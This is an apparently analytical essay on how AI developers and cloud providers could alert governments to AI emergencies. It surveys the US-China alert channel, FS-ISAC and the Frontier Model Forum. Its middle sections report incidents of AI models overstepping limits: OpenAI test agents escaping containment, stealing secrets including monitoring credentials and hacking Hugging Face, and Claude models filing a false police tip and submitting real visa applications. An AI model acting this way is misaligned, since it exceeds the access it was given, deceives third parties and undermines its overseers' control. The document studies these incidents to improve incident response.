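# How AI Developers and Cloud Providers Could Report Emergencies to an International Alerting Body

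## Who sees an AI emergency first, and whom they can tell today

An AI emergency is an ongoing or imminent event involving an AI system, serious enough that other states need to act within hours or days. For example, someone might steal a very capable model, or a model might break into computer systems its operator never meant it to access. Governments have standing arrangements for warning each other about nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks. An alerting body would be an international organisation that does the same for AI, taking in warnings and passing them to states. As of December 2026, no such body appears to serve all countries.

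The first people to notice an AI emergency will probably work for a frontier developer or a cloud provider. Frontier developers, of which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best known, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Cloud providers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out the data-centre computing that developers use to train and run those models. A company that does both, as Google does, can see much more than a company that does only one.

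### What companies and governments can see

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can see most of the model's inputs and outputs. It can store the text, run automatic filters over it and have staff read whatever the filters flag. Records are more detailed for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. An agent's log can list every command it ran and every outside address it contacted, and is usually the best evidence of what the agent did if it accessed something it should not have.

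In one such case, reported in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service in June 2026 during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone's individual records had been opened. Although the system belonged to the Australian government, a company in another country presumably had the fullest record of the exercise.

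Developers also hold their own test results. Before a release they measure, for instance, how well a model finds and exploits flaws in software, so they tend to learn of a dangerous ability before outsiders do. They can also see who signed up, how they paid, and whether many seemingly separate customers are sending suspiciously similar requests. Their security staff watch over the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without the developer.

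A developer cannot see what people do with a model's weights once it has published them for anyone to download, or once someone has stolen a copy. Some business customers also have contracts under which the developer keeps no record of their requests.

A cloud provider knows who the customer is, or at least who pays the bill, which may be a reseller. It also knows how many chips the customer is using and for how long, and how much data is moving to which addresses. A large training run is fairly easy to recognise from outside, because thousands of chips work in step for weeks. The content of the work is harder to see, because customers encrypt their data, contracts restrict what the provider may look at, and some chips keep even their working memory encrypted against the data centre's owner. So a provider may notice that a week-old account has just started several hundred chips and is downloading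 a huge file from an unfamiliar address, but be unable to tell whether the file is a stolen model or a film studio's footage.

Governments usually see neither the logs nor the servers. A cyber agency can spot an attack on its own networks, an intelligence service may pick up signs of a theft, and some governments test models before release when the developer gives them access. They learn about most other incidents only if someone tells them. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (2026), Sara Al-Sayed, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, writes that US regulation is light, that companies give the government access to models voluntarily, and that some recent hacking incidents came to light only because the companies reported them. Some of the breaches since July 2026 surfaced months after they happened. This is decent evidence that governments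 depend on companies to tell them about incidents, though it cannot show how many incidents no company has reported.

### Why one government is not enough

In a hypothetical case, a developer in California discovers on a Saturday night that someone has copied the weights of its newest model. The model has a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, so the file is a terabyte and takes about thirteen minutes to transfer over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. By the time the engineer on call confirms that the alarm is real, there are copies on rented servers in Ireland, Brazil and Malaysia.

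The developer knows which model is gone and what it can do. It may also know the addresses the file went to, but it has no power over the machines there. Three cloud providers each see one new customer with a large file, and none of them knows about the other two. If the developer calls the US government that night, the government will know what the developer knows and can send investigators to the developer's offices, but it can't send them into a data centre in Malaysia. The Malaysian authorities could enter the data centre, but they have no reason to look there.

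Suppose the warning reaches only Ireland, and the Irish police have the servers there switched off within the hour. The thieves still have two copies that work exactly as well as the original, so they have lost very little, and they now know that someone is after them. The warning can do much good only if it reaches all three countries at roughly the same time, before the thieves move the file again.

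The developer would probably call the three cloud providers itself. This might work if it has the right addresses and if a night-shift manager in São Paulo is willing to cut off a paying customer at a stranger's request. But the developer cannot compel anyone to act or seize a disk. Calling the three providers also would not help a fourth country, whose banks may be the thieves' first target and whose government would want a few hours to prepare.

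### Incidents, alerts and reports

Several words that people use loosely need to be kept apart, and the same theft will do to explain them.

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system causes harm, is compromised, or crosses a limit that its operator set. The theft is an incident from the moment the file leaves the company's network. If a cap on outgoing transfers had stopped the file from leaving, the event would have been a *near miss*, which is something that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. Not every incident is an emergency. No foreign government would need to respond urgently to the theft of a weak, three-year-old model, but several would if the stolen model could break into banks.

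An *alert* is a short, early warning, sent before the facts are complete so that others can act. In this case it might be three lines listing what is missing, where the copies seem to be, and what the recipient should switch off. An *incident report* is a formal account of causes, damage and repairs that a company files with an authority, usually because a law requires it. An alert can be worth sending even if it turns out to be partly wrong, but the same errors in an incident report could get the company into trouble, so its lawyers have a reason to wait. Much of the difficulty in getting companies to send warnings seems to come from treating alerts as if they were incident reports.

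### From a company's alarm to another state

A warning must pass through many steps to get from an engineer in California to an official in Brasília, and it can stall at any of them. Staff must first decide that they have an emergency. They may want to warn other companies at once, perhaps through an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), where firms in one industry exchange threat warnings. Their lawyers must work out which governments the company is legally required to tell, how soon and in what form, and whether it must also tell shareholders.

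A company can report by one of two routes. In *direct reporting*, it alerts the international body itself. In *routed reporting*, it tells its home government, meaning the government of the country where it is headquartered, and that government decides whether to tell the alerting body. On either route, export law may forbid sending some of the technical detail abroad. The company will also want to know what consequences it could face for reporting. A *safe harbour*, a rule that shields it from specified legal consequences when it reports as required, would make reporting easier. Governments also need to send warnings back, because when they learn of a threat, sometimes from secret sources, they have to reach the people who can patch the system or shut it down. Someone must be available to handle alerts at every step, so working alert systems have *focal points*, offices that a state or company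 names to send and receive alerts at any hour.

Little of this is unique to AI. Drug companies and the World Health Organization have built a comparable reporting system for the side effects of medicines, and technology firms and governments have built one for terrorist videos.

### The channel between the United States and China

The closest thing to an international alert line for AI is a US proposal to China. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and suggested that each government notify the other of certain AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the threshold was an incident serious enough to qualify as a national security event. Bessent presented the idea as a means of communication, well short of a treaty. The US kept export controls on AI chips out of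 the talks, although Beijing had long wanted to reopen that issue.

The two presidents agreed to it within a week. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical. The White House wrote of "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese text uses "AI incidents" instead. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, has one sentence on the channel. The two governments also set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and planned its next round for November.

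AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a warning from American and Chinese experts who meet in an unofficial dialogue. They warn that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. A quick message over such a line, saying "this is ours, it is an accident, we are trying to stop it", could matter a great deal if the other side believed it.

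How the line would work is much less clear. When the White House announced it, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what the two sides would tell each other. In a speech on 10 November, seven weeks after the agreement, Bessent said the two sides still expected to establish a direct channel so that either nation could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* noted that he gave no start date and no detail on how the governments would handle an alert.

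So the public record on the three things a company would most want to know is thin:

- **Triggers.** There are two phrases, "national security events" from the September proposal and "serious incidents" from the November speech, and no criteria behind either.
- **Operators.** On 17 November EconoTimes found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel.
- **Response times.** Bessent's "promptly" describes the sending of an alert. What the receiving government should do next, and how fast, neither side has said.

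In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria for giving notice and some common idea of how to respond, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. That seems right, because once a line exists, governments will draw conclusions from silence on it, and two governments with different thresholds for giving notice will interpret the same silence differently.

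The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that President Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, but it does not mention the incident channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on guardrails and adds that, by Trump's account, the two leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next steps were still unclear four days later, when the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, scheduled a public discussion titled *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* By early December, neither government appears to have announced that the channel was working.

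Even if the line worked, companies could not use it directly. As Bessent describes it, one nation alerts the other, so a developer would have to tell its home government and hope that the government passed the message on. Stanciuc cites a report in Nikkei, the Japanese newspaper, that the American side meant to ask laboratories in both countries to share threat information, but the announcements that followed mention no such plan.

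Al-Sayed thinks this is the central weakness. People often propose the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers as the model for the new channel. The United States and Russia still use these offices, which grew out of a 1987 US-Soviet agreement, to send each other short formatted notices around the clock under arms control treaties. The arrangement suits nuclear weapons because the state that sends the notice owns the missiles and knows what it has done with them. With AI, private firms have the knowledge. Al-Sayed concludes that copying the nuclear model would be pointless unless governments also regulated the companies and held them to account.

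It may be too strong to call a channel between states "pointless" without mandatory reporting. Companies have reported some incidents voluntarily, and a government that has received such a report would be better off with a line to Beijing than without one. But companies choose what they volunteer, and they have the most reason to keep quiet about failures that are their own fault. Governments can't pass on reports they never receive.

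### Other intergovernmental bodies

Two other arrangements are sometimes suggested, but neither is designed to take alerts from companies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs an online monitor of AI incidents that works from press articles, so it can list an incident only after the press has reported it. Its entry on the 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, contains an AI-written summary and classification, a list of news stories, and a notice that none of it represents the OECD's official view.

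The second is the network of government AI institutes, which several governments launched in 2024 and later renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare methods for testing models. Some know the developers well enough to get a call at night, but the network has no public alert line for companies.

The Californian developer would therefore contact the US government first. The channel to the Chinese government wouldn't help even if it were running, since none of the stolen copies is in China. To reach the governments of Ireland, Brazil and Malaysia, the developer would rely on American diplomats or on whichever officials its staff happened to know.

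## Deciding that an event is an emergency

Before the Californian developer can warn anyone, its staff have to notice an odd log entry and decide that it is urgent enough to wake colleagues. They have to find out whose system caused it and check whether a person told the system to do it. They also need a rough idea of how bad the event is and whether its effects have crossed a border. Then someone with the authority to contact outsiders has to do so. These steps rarely happen in order, and one early judgement that seems reasonable can mean that nobody outside the company is warned.

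OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed enough about their incidents of 2026 for outsiders to follow much of this day by day.

### What OpenAI and Hugging Face knew in July

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers store and share AI models and datasets. OpenAI later reconstructed in a technical report who knew what on which day. *Incident 1604* (AI Incident Database, 2026), an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the same dates for the two public announcements.

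| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 16th | Announces that an autonomous AI system has broken in, apparently without knowing whose it is | Has not connected its tests with any break-in |
| 17th | Hears from OpenAI | Contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19th | – | Gets an alert about unusual activity, traces it to a hacking test and starts shutting the test down, but sees no link to Hugging Face |
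| 20th | Tells OpenAI that it has already replaced two of the credentials, and that an OpenAI server's name and the same outside account appear in its own evidence | Finds Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents kept in an outside account, and contacts Hugging Face |
| 21st | – | Announces that its models were responsible |

OpenAI was in touch with Hugging Face on 17 July, but apparently neither company knew that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face knew it had been attacked but not by whom, and OpenAI's staff didn't yet know that there was a victim. It isn't clear whether Hugging Face had spotted the OpenAI server's name by then, and OpenAI was asking only what any worried customer would ask. The link became fairly obvious once the two companies compared credentials, server names and accounts on 20 July.

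OpenAI then told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day, but the problem was in the eight weeks before.

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents in a way nobody had planned, and agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The on-call staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an internal service crashed, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline and told the software's maker about the flaw the next day, and the tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, agents were on the internet again, and the break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July.

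Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI partly agrees, writing that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time why the agents' messages to one another mattered. The people on call seem to have dealt competently with the immediate problem, which was whether to stop a test in June and how to repair a service in July. As far as OpenAI's account shows, nobody was responsible for connecting the events of May, June and July.

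Even the last alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, came more than five hours before responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool.

### Anthropic's October disclosures

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published a review of "unintended" things its Claude models had done during tests. In the best-known case, described in ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026), Anthropic had set a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model opened a police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form, posing as someone who might have information.

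The fake murder tip did no visible damage. Philadelphia police found it in the site's records, marked as spam, only after Anthropic told them about it. The department still called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the incident unacceptable (The Straits Times, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026).

In a second case, described in Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department processed none of them.

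| | Event | Company finds it | Company tells those affected | Company tells the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
| Visa forms | May and August | by 9 October | by 9 October | 9 October |

The police complaint combines two delays. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to report it, so nearly nine-tenths of the wait came before anyone at the company knew there was anything to report. The visa forms probably also went unnoticed at first, because if someone had noticed the one in May, the 19 in August should not have happened. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would shorten only the nine days between finding the tip and reporting it.

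To shorten the 72 days, someone has to read the logs. Before these cases came out, members of Congress were pressing Anthropic about separate incidents from earlier in the year. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked whether anyone had seen unexpected network traffic before 23 July, whether anyone had collected the logs, and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". Humans can't read all the logs. Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, told Congress in October that there is so much data that developers now rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch models under test (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

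A nine-day delay was perhaps tolerable for a tip that had gone into a spam folder, but it would be too long for stolen model weights. In the Californian case, the weights took thirteen minutes to leave the building.

### What US agencies count as a control incident

A week after Anthropic's review, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). This voluntary guidance for companies that train and test advanced agents has the most exact official definitions so far.

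In a *control incident*, one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may be explicit or implicit, but they must be intended to define the task or maintain human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, which excludes actions that hackers trick an agent into taking with a planted message. An incident can count even if it affects no one outside the company. A *control near-miss* is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

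The agencies contrast a control incident, in which an AI system is the source, with a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. The July break-in was both, with OpenAI's agents as the source and Hugging Face as the target. Theft of a model's weights by people is only a cybersecurity incident, since no agent acted on its own. A company that warned outsiders only of control incidents would therefore not report such a theft, even though it is one of the worst things that could happen to the company.

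By these definitions, OpenAI had at least a near-miss on 27 June. It had a control incident on 5 July, once its investigators knew that agents were behind the administrator-level takeover. Hoefer thinks the visa forms fit the definition of a control incident well. The police tip is a less clear case, because Anthropic had told the model to carry out tasks on random web pages and it carried one out, though presumably nobody meant it to lie to the police.

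Four days after the guidance came out, an NSA (2026) press release described control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts", a condition that is not in the formal definition. An engineer who had read only the press release might well have dismissed the signals of June and early July, because nothing outside OpenAI appeared to have been harmed at that point.

The definition covers far more than emergencies. It puts a break-in at another company in the same class as a batch of useless visa forms. The agencies tell companies to set their own criteria and scores for ranking events by severity, and list severity scoring among the areas for future work. Until there is a common scale, two developers could both follow the guidance and rate the same event differently.

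### Triggers for telling other countries

Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, try to pick out the incidents that other countries need to hear about. They propose eight checks, in this order:

1. Was AI a cause of the event?
2. Is the event in scope? Military use, for example, is not.
3. Does it match one of a few immediate triggers? These include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control.
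4. Does it stand alone, or is it part of a pattern of related events?
5. How severe is the harm, on a scale of five levels?
6. Do countries need to cooperate to stop it spreading?
7. Does any irreversible harm reach beyond the country concerned?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a poorly controlled risk that matters to other developers or countries?

An event that meets the third check is reported to other countries immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm. Developers can no longer monitor weights once they are stolen, so waiting for proof of harm would delay the report until it was too late.

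In July, though, the immediate triggers would not have helped much. Neither OpenAI's case nor Anthropic's seems to have involved weapons or stolen weights. "Loss of control" describes what happened at OpenAI from 8 July, but OpenAI learned of it on 19 and 20 July, when it was already shutting down the tests. On 5 July, the staff had just taken the affected service offline and probably believed they had regained control. Gomez and Machado acknowledge that loss of control still lacks good working definitions, but a single form on a police website wouldn't meet any sensible one.

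Severity would not have settled whether these events were emergencies either. Axios reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, fully controlled at least one of them and downloaded four private code repositories. That is serious for Hugging Face, but far less severe than a blackout or a bank failure. The forms and the tip would rank at the bottom of any severity scale.

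The sixth check makes a better case for an international alert in July, which Hugging Face could have sent. On 16 July it knew that an autonomous system had broken in, but apparently not who was running the system, how to switch it off or whom it might attack next. A list of the addresses involved could have helped governments and companies elsewhere, and OpenAI might have recognised its own. The event looked most like an AI emergency at that stage, when the people dealing with it knew least. Four days later both firms knew the source and the tests were stopping, so foreign governments had little left to do. Crossing a border is not enough by itself to justify an international alert. OpenAI's model had also entered an Australian government system in June, and Australia hardly needed other states to respond within hours.

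Anthropic's cases come closest to passing the pattern check. Each is trivial, but Anthropic traced most of them to what it calls "persistence", Claude's habit of working around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task. OpenAI's agents were also trying to finish their tests, and Google and Meta reported escapes that summer too. Other developers would want to know about a shared flaw like that, but they could learn of it from an ordinary report, without an urgent alert to ministers.

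For OpenAI, the near-miss check would have been the most useful of the eight. An alert on 5 July would have come six days before the break-in began. Hugging Face could not have learned from the alert that it was the next target, but other developers running similar tests could have checked whether their own agents were escaping.

Under a 2025 proposal, the developer would instead write a "national security case", an argument that its model does not endanger national security, and then report anything that weakens the argument. If OpenAI's case had depended on test agents being unable to reach the internet, what the internal team saw in May would have been reportable, weeks before most other triggers would have applied. Anthropic's first visa form would also have been reportable if Anthropic's case had assumed that tests stay inside the test environment.

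This rule ties reporting to a claim the company has already made, so nobody has to argue about how much harm is enough to require a report. But the company writes the claim, and a developer that expects to report every weakness in its safety case has a reason to keep the case vague, since a vague case is harder to weaken. If developers had to write cases only for models they release, the rule would also have missed the internal prototype that did most of the work in July, which OpenAI never meant to release. And because a case can weaken slightly without anyone being in danger, these reports seem better suited to specialists in the home government than to an international alert line.

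### False alarms, late warnings and who decides

Outsiders can't tell how unusual the alarm on 27 June would have looked that day, even though the signals of May and June look like obvious warnings in hindsight. OpenAI's report covers the alarms that turned out to matter, and its on-call staff presumably saw many others that didn't.

A company should warn, even on thin evidence, when the expected harm from warning too late is greater than the expected harm from a false alarm. If *p* is the probability that the event is a real emergency, *L* is the harm from a late warning, and *F* is the harm from a false alarm, the company should warn when *p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*). For example, if a late warning would do fifty times as much harm as a false alarm, the company should warn whenever it thinks the chance of a real emergency is above about 2%.

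However, *F* grows with use. Johnson reports that many of the developers' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have happened over the summer of 2026. A thousand alerts in ninety days would be about eleven a day. The official in Brasília would soon stop reading them, and would then miss the alert about a real emergency. Hoefer notes that the White House's AI task force has demanded that developers "immediately disclose" incidents involving their models. If companies applied that demand to every control incident and sent the reports abroad, they would produce roughly this many alerts.

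Different responses need different thresholds. Pausing a test loses some hours of computing, and telling an executive takes a phone call, so both should happen on weak evidence. An alert to other states should be rarer, but the sender can mark it as provisional and withdraw it if necessary. Waiting for a full account would take too long. OpenAI's technical report appeared 36 days after the company's first announcement, and outside researchers were still publishing reconstructions of the attack in late September.

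Someone must also be responsible for the decision. In June it fell to whoever was on call. OpenAI has since said that it will define which behaviours staff must escalate, name the teams that must take part, and decide who may pause work, isolate systems or coordinate notices to affected parties. Its list of such decisions does not mention warning governments. The three US agencies want executives more personally involved in pausing and restarting work. That seems wise for restarting, which can wait until Monday. For pausing work and sending a first short alert, it would probably be better to have a duty officer who can act alone and inform an executive afterwards.

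### How a cloud provider's decision differs

For a cloud provider, by contrast, the incident is usually in a customer's system. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a team that helps customers with security incidents around the clock. *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2026), written by the head of that team, places its work on "the customer side of the shared responsibility model". Under that model, the provider secures the underlying machines and customers secure what they run on them.

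The July break-in shows that this division may leave a provider with little to report. OpenAI's agents also misused an application that a customer was running on Modal, a New York cloud company, and attacked Hugging Face from there. Modal has confirmed that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". A provider watching only for breaches of its own platform would therefore have had no reason to raise an alarm, even while the agents were using its machines to attack another company.

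The provider also has less evidence. Saul writes that customers often lack records of what their AI systems were asked, what they answered and how their agents reached decisions, and that logs not collected before an incident can't be recovered afterwards. The provider can't get these logs from a customer who never kept them. But it can see activity across accounts, so it might notice five unrelated customers sending data to the same unfamiliar address, a pattern none of them could see alone.

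Developers and providers also have to decide what to do while they investigate. A developer can usually stop its own test and lose little, but a provider that cuts off a customer before confirming an emergency may take down a hospital's booking system. Even customers who know their own systems get this wrong. Saul describes cases in which containment did more damage than the attacker because no one had worked out beforehand which systems depended on which. He wants customers to agree in advance on who may accept such damage. A provider could prepare in the same way, but it would be accepting damage on behalf of someone else.

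A cloud provider's natural first step is to call the customer. This works when the customer is a developer that has lost control of its AI agents, but if the customer is a thief, the call will warn them to move the stolen file. When a week-old account is using several hundred chips and has made an enormous download, the provider might do better to first ask the large developers whether any of them has had a file of that size stolen.

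Nobody has yet settled how far a cloud provider's responsibility extends. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a May meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities, lists clarifying responsibilities among "model developers, deployers, and users" as future work. Companies that only rent out computers don't fit clearly into any of those groups.

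## Warning other companies

A cloud provider that wants to ask the large developers about a stolen model needs to know whom to call, and whoever answers needs some confidence that rivals will not use an admission of theft against their company. Banks faced a similar problem decades ago and solved much of it by setting up an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC).

### How banks warn one another

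The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) is a non-profit that has passed threat warnings between financial firms for more than 25 years. Over 5,000 firms in 75 countries take part, according to FS-ISAC's *2025 year in review*. Its members elect the board. FS-ISAC's *Who we are* describes its coverage as "follow-the-sun", which usually means that teams in different time zones take turns so that coverage is continuous.

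Under FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, only regulated financial firms and their trade associations can be full members. Regulators can't see the channels, except for authorised staff who need the information to protect their own agency's systems. Presumably a bank would be less frank about a break-in if regulators who could fine it were able to read its reports. FS-ISAC also runs a separate forum for central banks and regulators, where they too can submit warnings anonymously.

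Suppose a bank finds unfamiliar malware on a server. An analyst there can post the details in FS-ISAC's alert system, email them, or send them to FS-ISAC's intelligence staff. Software confirms that the sender is a member and extracts technical clues, such as the addresses the malware contacts. FS-ISAC compares these with earlier reports and alerts the members likely to need the information, naming the bank only if it agrees. Members can feed the clues automatically into their own defences. FS-ISAC's *Incident Response* explains that in a major incident, staff also open a chat channel for all members, sometimes add a private one for the firms directly hit, and may hold a briefing call at short notice.

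So the other banks don't know who sent the warning, but they do know that FS-ISAC has checked the sender.

Each message also carries a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, which tells recipients how far they may pass it on. FS-ISAC uses four:

| Label | Who may see the message |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the recipients the sender has chosen |
| AMBER | Staff at the receiving firm who need it, and contractors who help protect the firm and must keep it confidential |
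| GREEN | Also peers, and trusted partners in government and critical infrastructure, but never through a public channel |
| WHITE | Anyone |

A message without a label counts as AMBER. If AI companies adopted the same rules and an engineer forgot to label a warning, cloud providers could act on it but could not forward it to the Malaysian police. They could forward it if it were labeled GREEN.

In finance, FS-ISAC, a private body, already links companies to several governments. It has formal arrangements with CISA in the United States, the National Cyber Security Centre in Britain and Europol, the EU's police agency, and informal ones with Interpol and with cyber agencies in the Netherlands, Singapore and Australia. But it never gives a member's information to any of these agencies without that member's explicit permission, so a warning can stay inside the membership if a bank refuses or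 its lawyers are unavailable.

### Who contributes and who only listens

Some warning systems let participants receive warnings without sharing any. For example, US community banks and credit unions with less than $1 billion in assets can choose to receive only FS-ISAC's critical notices, without taking part in its member platforms.

Participants contribute very unevenly to Automated Indicator Sharing, a government exchange that CISA has run since 2016. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), reports that one private participant supplied 89% of the 2024 clues in the collection open to everyone and 83% of those in the collection for federal agencies. In 2022, after one federal participant stopped contributing, the yearly total fell from about 9.9 million clues to 0.8 million. The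 number of participants from outside the federal government fell from 252 in 2020 to 87 in 2024. The auditors asked 135 participants for their views. The ten who replied found the exchange useful, but participants who find it useful may be more likely to reply.

The 2024 figures somewhat exaggerate the imbalance, because the main contributor was a security platform forwarding clues from its own customers. They also count clues without measuring how useful they were. Still, a single participant twice supplied most of the exchange's volume, which membership numbers alone would not have shown.

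Large firms, which have the most information to share, also seem to prefer sharing it in smaller groups. American Banker's *A Glimmer of Hope for Cyberthreat Data Sharing* describes banks forming subgroups inside FS-ISAC, one of them reportedly created by the eight largest banks and several others. In 2016, after a meeting that included the six biggest US banks, FS-ISAC set up a separate unit for threats to the whole financial system. Fortune's *U.S. Banking Group Forms Unit Aimed at Reducing Cyber Risk* (2016) reported the launch.

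### The Frontier Model Forum

AI developers started with the small group. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that works on the safety of the most capable models, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to warn one another about certain risks, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out in three categories:

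- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws in a model or its safeguards. An example is a jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request that gets a model to ignore its restrictions.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including details of who is behind them and how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously.

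The Californian theft would fit under threats. The July break-in fits less well, because OpenAI's agents carried out the attack. OpenAI could have told the others that its models could escape a test and hack a company, since that is a capability of concern, but the agreement has no separate category for incidents.

Recipients are also limited in what they may do with a warning. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving threat detection, testing models, and looking for weaknesses in the recipient's own systems. The list does not include passing the warning to a government or to a company outside the Forum, so a member that wanted to do this would probably have to ask the sender first, much as FS-ISAC does.

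In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. Members had shared information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and the Forum had used this material to develop guidance on requests that could serve either harmless or dangerous ends. This is a reasonable sign that rivals will share sensitive information. But the report gives no numbers, so outsiders can't tell how many warnings members exchanged, whether one company supplied most of them, or how long they took to arrive.

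The members' shared interest was easiest to see in April. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company agreed to use the Forum to share information about Chinese attempts to copy their models. The copying technique, called distillation, involves sending a strong model many questions and training a weaker model on the answers, which transfers some of its ability without stealing the weights. OpenAI has confirmed that it takes part, according to Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies*.

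All three companies in the April arrangement lose money to the same outsiders, so each gains from hearing what the others have seen, even if antitrust law makes them cautious. The arrangement is weak evidence that a company would warn its competitors after its own agents had broken into someone else's servers, because it would be telling them about its own mistake.

The May 2026 brief is mostly about keeping three activities separate. *Information sharing* is continuous, usually voluntary, and goes in many directions. *Incident reporting* goes one way, from a company to an authority, after an event that meets set criteria. *Incident response* is containing the damage while it is happening. The Forum worries that companies would tell each other less about problems if doing so could trigger a legal duty to report them. It would rather have companies share near misses through voluntary channels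 than report them under broad laws.

The Forum's members would be bound by those laws, so they have an interest in keeping them narrow, but the worry is still plausible. A bigger difficulty for an international link is that an alert doesn't fit any of the three activities. A particular event triggers it, as with a report, but it goes to several recipients who may each need to reply. The Forum also advises setting reporting deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis. Applying that advice to alerts would make them arrive too late to be useful.

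### Who is outside the Forum

In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, the Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), named the same six members to Congress in June 2026. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, a dated list that runs to the end of July, shows no announcement of a new member since Amazon and Meta. The Forum has been planning to try sharing with other frontier developers.

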